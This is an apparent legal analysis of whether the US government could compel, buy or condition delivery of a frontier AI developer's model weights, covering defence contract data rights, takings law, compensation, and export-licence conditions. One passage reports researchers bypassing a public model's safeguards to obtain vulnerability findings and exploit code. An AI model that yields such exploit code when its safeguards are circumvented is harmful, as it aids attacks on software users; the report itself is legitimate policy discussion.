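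Careless paperwork could give the Pentagon legal rights in the copy it already has. If the weights count as noncommercial software that Larkfield "otherwise provided", the government gets at least restricted rights in them, including the right to modify them. If Larkfield also omitted the required restrictive marking from the file, officials may presume that the government has unlimited rights. Larkfield would normally have six months to ask for a correction, and it could not hold the government liable for anything disclosed before the marking was corrected. A prototype agreement would avoid these presumptions unless the parties adopted them, but vague wording would leave the parties in dispute over what they had meant.

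Physical possession also affects who has to go to court. While Larkfield holds the only copies, the Pentagon has to find a way to make it deliver one. Once a usable copy is on the Pentagon's servers, officials can keep using it, and Larkfield has to bring a claim. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the Navy had infringed copyright by copying a 3D graphics program onto hundreds of thousands of computers without the usage tracking the parties had agreed on. Bitmanagement asked for almost $600 million, but the trial court later awarded it $154,400. Larkfield might not have a copyright claim, because a computer calculates the weights and copyright generally requires a human author. Without one, it would have to rely on its contract and trade-secret law.

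### The "any lawful use" directive

In his January memorandum, Hegseth gave the Defense Department 180 days to adopt "any lawful use" language. That deadline passed in July, and the department is not known to have withdrawn the directive. In October it issued model language for AI purchases, but MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes terms about factual accuracy and ideological neutrality, not permitted uses.

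The directive instructs the department's own officials, so a developer is not bound by the new language until it signs a contract containing it. The Pentagon cannot normally add the language to an existing contract without the developer's agreement. It tried to get that agreement from Anthropic by threatening to use the DPA against the company.

A developer that accepts this contract language gives up its say over how the military uses the model, but does not promise to deliver the weights. The language would matter more for a copy on a classified network, because the developer could no longer object to a particular military use. It could still object if the Pentagon copied the weights elsewhere or retrained the model, unless the contract also allowed that.

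### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing programmes, proposed similar terms for AI systems on 6 March 2026. Its draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce outputs on the basis of the contractor's discretionary policies. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), contractors would have kept ownership of their base models and would not have had to retrain them or alter their weights. The clause would have overridden commercial licence terms the government had already accepted, according to LexBlog (2026).

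The proposal threatened customised models more than base models. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* says the government could have broad ownership of "Custom Development", including modifications and configurations. A version of Larkfield's model that the company had tuned for an agency could have counted as Custom Development, even though Larkfield still owned the original.

The GSA revised the draft in June after industry criticism and issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. The clause applies only when the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final version adds protections for contractors' ownership of their pre-existing commercial intellectual property.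 The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause also covers the portability and deletion of data. An agency's right to take its own data elsewhere does not include a right to take the model.

The clause could still affect defence purchases. The DFARS software rules do not apply to software the Pentagon buys through GSA schedule contracts, which are standing price lists open to many agencies. If a military office ordered Larkfield's service that way, Larkfield would need to check the GSA's terms as well as its own licence.

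### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress may change the DFARS defaults in the annual defence bill. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that under the House version the government would receive government-purpose rights in all technical data and software under a contract, subcontract or other agreement, unless the company proves that the government should have lesser rights. The Senate committee's version covers only noncommercial products and services. Defense Daily quotes it as applying to material "delivered under a contract, subcontract or other agreement".

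The words "other agreement" appear in both accounts and seem to include prototype agreements. If so, a developer that now negotiates its data rights from scratch would instead have to argue against a default of government-purpose rights. Larkfield could do this fairly easily for weights it trained with its own money, at least if it kept good spending records, but much less easily for a model it had tuned at public expense. Neither default would be enough to compel delivery, because the Pentagon would still need a contract term requiring Larkfield to hand over the weights.

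A separate Senate provision would require competition for AI models and ensure that the government maintains "exclusive data rights". This phrase probably refers to the government's own data rather than the models, because the same section would stop companies from using government data to train commercial models. Both bills would widen the Pentagon's authority to reverse-engineer products, which could encourage officials to study weights already on their machines.

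The default-rights provisions are part of a wider campaign to give the military a "right to repair" its own equipment. *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (Robertson, 2026) reports that defence companies say this right would weaken protection for their intellectual property, while some scholars think patents and trade secrets would remain safe. The debate is mostly about technical data for maintaining equipment, so legislators may not have considered how the same wording would affect a tuned AI model.

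None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate failed to end debate on whether to take up its own, so The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted informal negotiations over the two versions. Those talks were unfinished in late November. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, has cast doubt on whether the final bill will include major right-to-repair reforms, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

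## Takings law: what the government would owe

A contract can fix the price of a copy in advance. If the government compels delivery without an agreed price, the developer can claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, whose Takings Clause reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". The clause requires the government to pay for property it takes, but it doesn't give any official the power to take it. In the steel case, the Supreme Court stopped the seizure even though the government argued that the companies could sue for their losses later.

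Federal officials who want private property usually bring a condemnation case, in which the government acquires title and a court sets the compensation. The general condemnation statutes cover only land. The main one, 40 U.S.C. 3113, lets officials condemn "real estate" only if another law authorises them to acquire it. Section 3114 lets the government take title as soon as it files a declaration and deposits its own estimate of the price. The armed forces' condemnation power, 10 U.S.C. 2663, covers land for purposes such as fortifications and training camps.

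Rule 71.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the procedure for condemning real estate and personal property (anything other than land and buildings), but a statute must authorise the condemnation. Condemning a data centre would not give the government Larkfield's files, because they would not pass with the land and the company could move them before it left.

### Secret data as property

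Larkfield can claim compensation only if its weights are property. The best authority on that question is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (Blackmun, 1984), a Supreme Court case about pesticide data. A company that wanted to sell a pesticide had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its health and safety data. A 1978 law let the EPA publish much of these data and consider them when competitors applied to sell similar products. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, sued. Blackmun, writing for the Court, held that the Takings Clause protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property. He noted that a company can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, much as it can a building. He rejected the EPA's argument that federal pesticide law overrode state property law, because he thought this would leave the Takings Clause with no force.

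Weights fit well within that case's definition of a trade secret, which covers information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who do not know or use it. Nearly every state protects trade secrets by statute, and Larkfield would not have to show that a human wrote the weights, as it might for copyright. But a developer that publishes its weights, or gives them to someone with no duty to keep them confidential, has no trade secret left for the government to take.

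Monsanto still lost on much of its data, because Blackmun made the result depend on what the government had promised when the company submitted the data. Before October 1972 the law included no promise of confidentiality, so the company could not reasonably expect any. From then until September 1978 a statute guaranteed secrecy and exclusive use for data that a company had marked as trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After that, a new law set out in advance how the EPA could use and publish companies' data. A company that knew these conditions and submitted data in return for permission to sell its product had made a voluntary exchange, which "can hardly be called a taking", provided the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

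The voluntary-exchange rule would matter most if the government demanded weights as a condition of a licence. It does not fit a direct order to Larkfield, because such an order offers the company nothing in return and no chance to decline. But the decision also shows a risk for developers that share secrets voluntarily. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose such secrets without authority, but Blackmun held that this was not a promise of confidentiality to the companies that submit them. Justice O'Connor reasonably disagreed, since a criminal penalty seems at least as reassuring as the 1972 statute. Her view did not prevail, so a developer that lets officials hold its weights should get an express promise in writing.

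### Raisins and the right to exclude

Weights on a drive are also personal property. A federal programme propped up the price of raisins by making growers set aside part of their crop for the government. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the raisins' market value plus a civil penalty. An appeals court sided with the government, partly because it thought personal property had less protection than land, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015) describes the programme as a categorical physical taking, which means the government owes compensation regardless of what the owner expected.

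The government had argued that growers accepted the programme's terms by choosing to sell raisins. According to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Court held that officials could not make growers give up property without compensation as a condition of selling in interstate commerce. It distinguished Monsanto's case because raisins are a healthy snack, not a dangerous pesticide. A model that can break into computer networks is arguably closer to the pesticide, but that comparison helps the government only if it is offering the developer permission to sell.

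If officials took the only drives holding Larkfield's weights, the government would probably owe compensation under the raisin case, Horne v. Department of Agriculture. Taking a copy is a harder case because Larkfield would still have its file, whereas the Hornes would have lost their raisins. The government could argue that it had taken nothing, or at least nothing whose loss would harm Larkfield.

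Larkfield would answer that it had lost the right to exclude others. Blackmun called that right central to the definition of a trade secret, and wrote that the owner loses its property once others are allowed to use the data. He considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data itself. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about land in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). According to the ABA Journal, the Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto employers' property was a physical taking, although the employers still owned and used the land.

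The government's best reply is in a footnote to the pesticide case, where Blackmun wrote that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. The Pentagon does not compete with Larkfield for customers. O'Connor also distinguished use inside an agency from disclosure to the public. But the EPA only read Monsanto's data to judge whether products were safe, whereas the Pentagon would run Larkfield's model instead of paying for it. A court would therefore probably treat an order for a working copy as a taking. The footnote would be more useful for reducing the amount owed than for defeating the claim, unless the Pentagon passed the copy to another AI developer.

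A freeze is much less likely to require payment, because the government restricts the weights without acquiring them. In such cases, judges weigh the character of the government's action, its economic impact and how far it upsets the owner's reasonable investment expectations. A ban on publishing the weights would cost Larkfield little, since it earns money by selling access. A ban on any use of the weights could destroy their value, but in 1992 the Supreme Court said that owners of commercial goods should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless.

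### Suing for the money afterwards

A right to compensation rarely stops a seizure that Congress has authorised. Blackmun held that a court should not forbid such a taking if the owner can sue for compensation, and that the government need not pay first. Owners usually sue under the Tucker Act, which lets the Court of Federal Claims hear constitutional claims for money against the United States. If a statute has its own payment procedure, as section 18 of the Selective Service Act does, a court may expect the owner to use that procedure first, then sue for any shortfall. A standing appropriation covers the judgments, so officials do not need a new vote in Congress to pay them.

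Larkfield would also struggle to argue that the taking was not for "public use", because national defence is an easier purpose to justify than that of the pesticide law. That law mainly helped Monsanto's competitors, but the Court accepted it because Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and bring products to market sooner.

### When the seizure was unlawful

Compensation is less certain if officials acted without legal authority. The leading decision concerns the CDC's covid eviction ban, which the Supreme Court had found almost certainly unlawful. Landlords sued for compensation, and the government argued that it owed nothing because the CDC had lacked the power to issue the ban. Prost (2024) rejected that argument for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears these claims, in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. US*, holding that an unlawful action can still be "authorized"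 for the purposes of takings law.

Under Prost's test, the government is normally liable if officials act within the general scope of their duties, for example by applying a statute in good faith. In 1888 the Supreme Court said the government would owe compensation for land the Secretary of War took for a dam, even if some of it lay outside the survey Congress had approved. But the government is usually not liable if officials ignore an explicit prohibition or another clear sign that Congress did not want the taking. In 1910 the Court refused to make the government pay for a basement an agency had occupied, because Congress had set a firm limit on the rent for the building. Prost found no such prohibition in the landlords' case. She also took Congress's one-month extension of the ban as a sign that Congress did not object to it.

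Applied to weights, the test gives different answers for different orders.

| Order to deliver a copy | Is compensation likely if a court finds the order unlawful? |
|---|---|
| Commerce directs Larkfield to accept a rated order, relying in good faith on the DPA | Yes |
| The Pentagon issues an allocation order that only Commerce has power to issue | Doubtful |
| The president uses section 18 without giving Congress the notice and waiting period it requires | Doubtful |
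| The president uses section 4882 when war is neither under way nor imminent | Doubtful |
| The president cites no statute | Very doubtful |

The doubtful entries rest on older cases that Prost distinguished from the landlords' claim. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for the period when an army general occupied property, because Congress had given the power to take it to the Secretary of War, who had not yet approved the occupation. Later courts refused compensation when the military skipped a required step in Congress, and when a statute applied only in a war or special emergency that had not arisen. In the steel case, where no statute authorized the order, the Supreme Court said its precedents cast doubt on whether the companies could recover for an unlawful seizure, but it did not decide the point.

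Larkfield's best argument for stopping an order may be that Congress prohibited it, but if Larkfield has already complied, the same argument could defeat its claim for money. Ligado Networks, which sued over a radio licence, avoided part of this problem. The government argued that Ligado's claim depended on some agencies having acted illegally. Taranto (2026) disagreed in *Ligado Networks LLC v. US* and, according to Fed Circuit Blog, read the complaint as at least implicitly alleging authorised conduct. Larkfield should likewise frame its claim as one for an unpaid price and leave out its complaints about legality.

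Judges still disagree about the landlords' case. The Federal Circuit refused a rehearing in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. US* (2025). Judge Chen agreed with the refusal, but he thought both readings of "authorized" were reasonable and asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Judge Dyk argued in dissent that more than a century of Supreme Court decisions had required actual legal authority. He wrote that in 18th-century England, the victim of an unauthorized seizure sued the officials who carried it out.

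Dyk's history is persuasive, but it would help a modern company little. Congress has since protected federal employees from personal liability for what they do as part of their jobs, and the government cannot normally be sued for policy choices that the law leaves to officials' discretion. If Dyk is right, Larkfield could ask a court to stop an unauthorised order but might receive nothing for the harm already done.

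The government had a strong financial reason to appeal, since Dyk had estimated that the landlords' claims could exceed $50 billion. But it let the deadline of 3 November 2025 pass, according to a trade association's account (Poist 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). The decision therefore binds the Court of Federal Claims unless the Supreme Court takes up the issue in another case.

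### Patents and copyrights

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a patent or copyright owner whose work the government uses without permission can sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get an order to stop the use. The same rule protects a contractor that uses a patent or copyright for the government with its authorisation or consent. Bitmanagement brought its claim against the Navy under this statute.

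Section 1498 does not help officials obtain model weights. It covers government use, and officials can already learn how a patented invention works from the published patent. Larkfield's weights are secret, and the section does not require the company to hand them over. The section also does not cover trade secrets, so Larkfield would need the Takings Clause, its contract or some other law to claim compensation for the weights themselves.

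The section could matter once officials had a copy of the weights. If Larkfield had patented the model's architecture or held copyright in the software that runs it, the Pentagon could use either and pay later. It could also hire another company to operate the model, and Larkfield could not sue that company for infringement.

### What the weights are worth

Suppose Larkfield spent $1 billion training its model. Over the model's life, the company expects to earn $6 billion after running costs, including $300 million from the government. For simplicity, these expected earnings are in today's money.

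Courts normally measure just compensation by market value at the time of the taking, a rule that Midpage's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* traces to a 1984 Supreme Court decision. Developers do not sell frontier weights on an open market, so a judge would have to use evidence such as costs, forecasts and licence fees to estimate what a willing buyer would pay. The Supreme Court has also held that compensation depends on what the owner loses, not what the government gains, so Larkfield could not claim compensation for the model's military value to the Pentagon.

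| Method | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of training | $1 billion |
| Lost government sales, if Larkfield keeps its copy | $300 million |
| Lost government sales plus a 5 per cent risk of a ruinous leak | $585 million |
| All future earnings, if Larkfield loses every copy | $6 billion |

Training cost is the easiest measure of compensation to prove, but the least useful. It is too high if the government takes only a copy, since Larkfield still has the model it paid for, and may be far too low if the government takes exclusive custody, since a buyer would pay for the model's expected earnings.

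Lost government sales are a better guide to the value of a copy. The Pentagon would stop buying a service it could run itself, while Larkfield's other customers would still bring in $5.7 billion. The government could object that no company is entitled to future government orders and that the Pentagon might have gone to a competitor anyway. But the government would still be using the model, and the $300 million in lost sales is evidence of what that use is worth. If the Pentagon let defence contractors run its copy for their own work, Larkfield could also claim for lost sales to those contractors.

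Larkfield could also claim for the risk that the government's copy leaks. If a leak would wipe out all of Larkfield's commercial earnings of $5.7 billion, a 5 per cent chance of one is an expected loss of $285 million, which nearly doubles the claim. Above about 5.3 per cent, the expected loss from a leak is larger than the claim for lost sales. These results depend heavily on the assumed probability, and a leak might destroy only part of the earnings.

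Larkfield should claim for the risk of a leak at the start, even though the government would call that risk speculative and suggest waiting to see whether a leak happens. A buyer would pay less for a business if a stranger held a copy of its main secret, so the risk lowers market value from the day of delivery. Later claims might also fail. If a foreign spy stole the Pentagon's copy, the government could say that the spy had taken the property, and a court might reject a claim for careless security as a challenge to official discretion.

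If the government took exclusive custody, it would have a good argument that it owes less than the full $6 billion. If Larkfield still has its training data, its engineers and access to chips, it could train a replacement for about $1 billion, so its loss would be that cost plus whatever it failed to earn in the meantime. This argument fails if the order also forbids Larkfield to build a similar model, as it probably would if officials thought the model too dangerous for private hands.

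Larkfield might not recover every loss the order caused. In 1925 the Supreme Court refused to compensate landowners for a business that failed when the government took their land. But in 1949 it let a laundry claim compensation for the value of its customer relationships after the army took over its plant, because the owner could not keep serving those customers elsewhere. An order for every copy of Larkfield's weights is closer to the laundry case, since it would shut down the service. The government could still refuse to pay for damage to Larkfield's other products or its reputation with investors.

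### Defences to paying

The government does not always have to pay for property it destroys in war. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, American army engineers blew up oil companies' terminals so the enemy could not use them. The government paid for oil and vehicles that the army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for the terminals because the army had "destroyed, not appropriated" them.

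Under that distinction, the government would owe nothing if soldiers wiped a data centre's drives because an enemy force was about to capture it. The Pentagon would still have to pay for a copy of the weights that it intended to use. The government might try to extend the case to destroying weights that hackers were stealing, but disconnecting the servers would usually stop the theft, and the case involved an invading army.

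The defence of public necessity works similarly in peacetime. A city can pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading and owe the owner nothing. In 1928 the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state cut down diseased cedar trees, without paying for them, to protect nearby apple orchards. If Larkfield's model had begun attacking hospitals and could not be contained, officials could use these cases to defend an order to delete it.

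To avoid paying compensation on grounds of necessity, the government would have to prove that there was an emergency. In 2013 the Federal Circuit let a landowner sue over timber that the Forest Service had deliberately burned while fighting a wildfire, because the government had not yet shown that the danger was imminent and the burning necessary. A prediction that a model might one day help criminals would fall well short of that standard. Necessity also justifies deleting a model better than it justifies taking custody of it, since officials who keep running the model cannot easily argue that its existence is the danger. Taking a dangerous model in order to use it looks like an ordinary taking, even if officials argue that it is safe only in government hands.

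Finally, the government often owes nothing for property it takes while enforcing the law. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors had seized a wholesaler's drugs as evidence against someone else and kept them until they expired. The Federal Circuit denied compensation even though the wholesaler had done nothing wrong. The FBI could therefore copy Larkfield's weights under a search warrant without paying for them. If the FBI then gave the copy to the Pentagon for military use, Larkfield would have a much better claim to compensation, because law enforcement would no longer be the reason the government had the weights.

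The government also does not have to pay for property it acquires through forfeiture. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that Michigan did not have to compensate a woman for her share of a car that her husband had used in a crime, even though she had not known about the crime. A valid forfeiture order against Larkfield's weights would likewise let the government keep them without compensation.

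## Conditions on export licences, contracts and permits

A government that cannot order a developer to hand over its weights, or does not want to pay for them, could make handing them over a condition of some permission the developer needs. Suppose a developer applies for a licence to install its model in a German data centre, and the Commerce Department offers to grant it if the developer deposits a copy of the weights with the Pentagon. The developer may refuse, but it would then lose the German business. The offer is lawful only if Commerce has the authority to require the licence and to attach that condition to it.

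### What needs an export licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president control exports of American goods, software and technology, including items with ordinary civilian uses. Congress told the president to use these controls only as far as necessary for national security or important foreign policy aims. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, and exporters need a licence to send a listed item to certain countries. They can send most unlisted items almost anywhere without one.

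Sending a file abroad is an export. The "deemed export" rule also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. If the Commerce Department put export controls on Larkfield's weights, the company might need a licence before letting a Canadian engineer on a work visa open the file in its California office.

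The export rules exempt published technology and software, so Commerce has little to bargain with once a developer releases its weights openly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have used this exemption for Fable 5 because the model was so widely available. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic let the public use the model but kept the weights secret.

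Commerce can also require a licence for an unlisted item by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used these confidential letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An official who wanted a developer's weights could use one to impose a licence requirement on the developer almost immediately.

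### The January 2025 rule on weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for transfers to most of the world, with an exception for many transfers to companies from the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule did not require anyone to deposit weights with the government.

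Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in June 2026 that it expected a replacement, but Commerce had not put weights back on the list when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month.

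### The June 2026 directive

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

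On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (News Times, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that this covered transfers to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Gizmodo reports that Lutnick cited a risk of military-intelligence use, without mentioning cybersecurity, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

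Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply but objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. The administration gave a different account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it had refused.

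On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under export control, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised officials expanded early access to future models, help from its technical staff and computing capacity for government tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s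 return* reports that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, though Anthropic says the commitments partly reflect work it was already doing with the government.

The directive restricted access to the models but did not transfer their weights to the government, and none of the commitments Anthropic announced included delivering weights. Still, Commerce imposed a requirement for its permission in one evening and received new promises from the company before restoring that permission. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps amount to licensing without a statute. It also cites OpenAI's decision on 26 June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

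### Whether Commerce could require the licence

Rozenshtein considers export controls most clearly applicable to weights because weights are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never received the weights; they sent questions to its servers and got answers back. Harvard Law Review questions whether such access is a "release" of technology, because the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access is not enough and has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

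Commerce could reply that access to a model lets rivals copy its abilities by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. This is a real risk, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing it. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answer probably does not count as a release just because rivals could use it for distillation. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking those answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

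The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the directive badly. 15 C.F.R. 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users linked to particular countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to foreigners everywhere. He also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. An ordinary is-informed letter may not need such a review, but Kessler's answer is weak under section 4817 unless officials had already identified such models as an emerging technology.

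Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the directive went beyond the ECRA. Legion also argued that Fable 5 was informational material, which IEEPA exempts from control, and asked the judge to set the directive aside.

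Anthropic did not join the case. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had withdrawn its claims, so no court decided whether using a model from abroad is an export. HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may do better to negotiate than to sue. If they negotiate, officials could obtain a great deal in return for lifting a requirement that a court might have struck down.

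Larkfield's German installation gives Commerce a much firmer legal basis to act than the company's existing service to European customers does. Installing the model means sending the weights abroad, which is plainly an export, but Larkfield would need a licence only if Commerce listed the weights or sent the company an is-informed letter.

### What the Constitution says about conditions

The unconstitutional conditions doctrine limits what the government may ask for in return for a permission. Officials can often deny a benefit for many reasons, but generally not because someone refuses to give up a constitutional right. For a developer asked to deposit its weights, that right would mainly be the right to compensation when the government takes its property.

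The Supreme Court's rules on conditions that require owners to give up property come from disputes over building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their beach. It argued that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Court held that the condition had no connection to that problem, because letting people walk along the beach would not improve the view from the road. Without such a connection, it said, the condition was a way of obtaining property without paying for it.

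*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a requirement of "rough proportionality" between what officials demand and the harm a project would cause, and it put the burden of showing this on the city. A shop owner wanted a bigger building and a paved car park. The city asked for part of her land for a public greenway beside a creek and for a cycle path. Both demands had some connection to the project, since paving increases flooding and a larger shop attracts traffic. But the city had not shown why flood control required public access to her land, or that the path would offset much of the extra traffic.

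In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court applied both tests to a demand for money and to a permit that officials refused after the owner rejected their terms. Larkfield could therefore challenge a deposit condition without first handing over the weights. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), which concerned a $23,420 traffic fee for a prefabricated house, the Court held unanimously that conditions set by legislation are not exempt from the tests, so Congress could not avoid them by writing a deposit condition into a statute.

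The Court treats conditions on speech separately. Congress required groups receiving federal money for HIV and AIDS work abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down that requirement for American groups. It held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the programme.

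In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the association claimed that New York's insurance regulator had used threats to press insurers to drop it because of its views on guns, and had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if that insurer complied. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech for them, and let the case go ahead.

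These speech cases would not normally protect Larkfield from a demand for a file. They could help if officials threatened its licence, or pressed its cloud company to drop it, because it had publicly criticised the Pentagon. Judges may disagree about when an official is punishing speech. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a California judge called the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic "unlawful retaliation". A divided appeals panel later accepted the Pentagon's security reasons for excluding the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

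### No right to export, and no right to a contract

The government would reply that Larkfield has no constitutional right to an export licence or a Pentagon contract. The Supreme Court said in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, and no company can insist that the Pentagon buy its product. Officials could argue that their power to refuse these benefits lets them attach conditions when they grant them.

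In *Koontz*, the Court rejected the argument that the government can attach any condition to a permit it is free to refuse. The unconstitutional conditions doctrine covers such discretionary benefits, because otherwise an official could demand anything in return for a permit.

The government has a better argument that a looser test than *Nollan* and *Dolan* applies. The Court has used those tests only for land-use permits, partly because a permit is often worth far more to an owner than the strip of land officials want. Many export licences are also worth far more to the applicant than what officials want in return, but no Supreme Court decision extends the tests to them. A judge might instead apply the voluntary-exchange rule from *Monsanto*, which requires only that a condition be rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

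Which test applies may depend on whether exporting is a privilege. The Court said in *Nollan* that building on one's own land is not a government benefit, and in *Horne* it said the same of selling raisins across state lines. Larkfield would argue that it, too, is only selling its own product. But Congress has unusually broad power over foreign trade, and governments have long restricted exports of dangerous technology. A court could therefore reasonably apply the looser test to an export licence.

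If the government paid the market value of the copy, Larkfield would lose most of its argument that the condition took property without compensation. Officials would still need a statute that allowed the condition.

### Weights for an export licence

Commerce can attach conditions to a licence. For the German installation, Commerce would mainly be concerned that someone might steal the weights from the data centre or that a hostile government might use them. It could therefore require encryption, restrict who may enter the building and ask for reports about customers.

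A permanent copy for the Pentagon would not address either concern, because the German copy would be just as easy to steal or misuse. The condition would therefore fail the connection test. It might fail even the looser test if Commerce gave no reason except that the Pentagon wanted the model. It would also be hard to reconcile with Congress's instruction to use export controls only as far as necessary.

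Commerce would have a better case for requiring a temporary copy to test the model before deciding on the licence, because a model's capabilities are plainly relevant to whether it should leave the country. Officials could point to the June 2026 pre-release review, which Wilson Sonsini reads as putting a copy of a model in government hands, although President Trump's order mentions only access. That review is voluntary, but Commerce would be relying on the ECRA to require a copy.

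Larkfield could reply that officials should run the tests on its servers. A judge applying the proportionality test would ask why that was not enough. Officials might say they needed a classified network to test the model against secret systems. That would be a reasonable answer if they promised to delete the copy afterwards and not to use it for anything else.

The ECRA also bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application (50 U.S.C. 4815(c)). Officials would say that a fee means money and that a deposit is a security measure. That is probably right for a test copy that they delete, but it is less convincing if the Pentagon keeps the copy and stops paying for Larkfield's service. By the estimate used earlier, that would save the government $300 million, so the deposit would look like payment in kind. The government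 could also argue that the section bars only charges for handling an application, not charges for approving it. That reading would make the rule nearly pointless, because an agency could process applications for free and then sell the licences.

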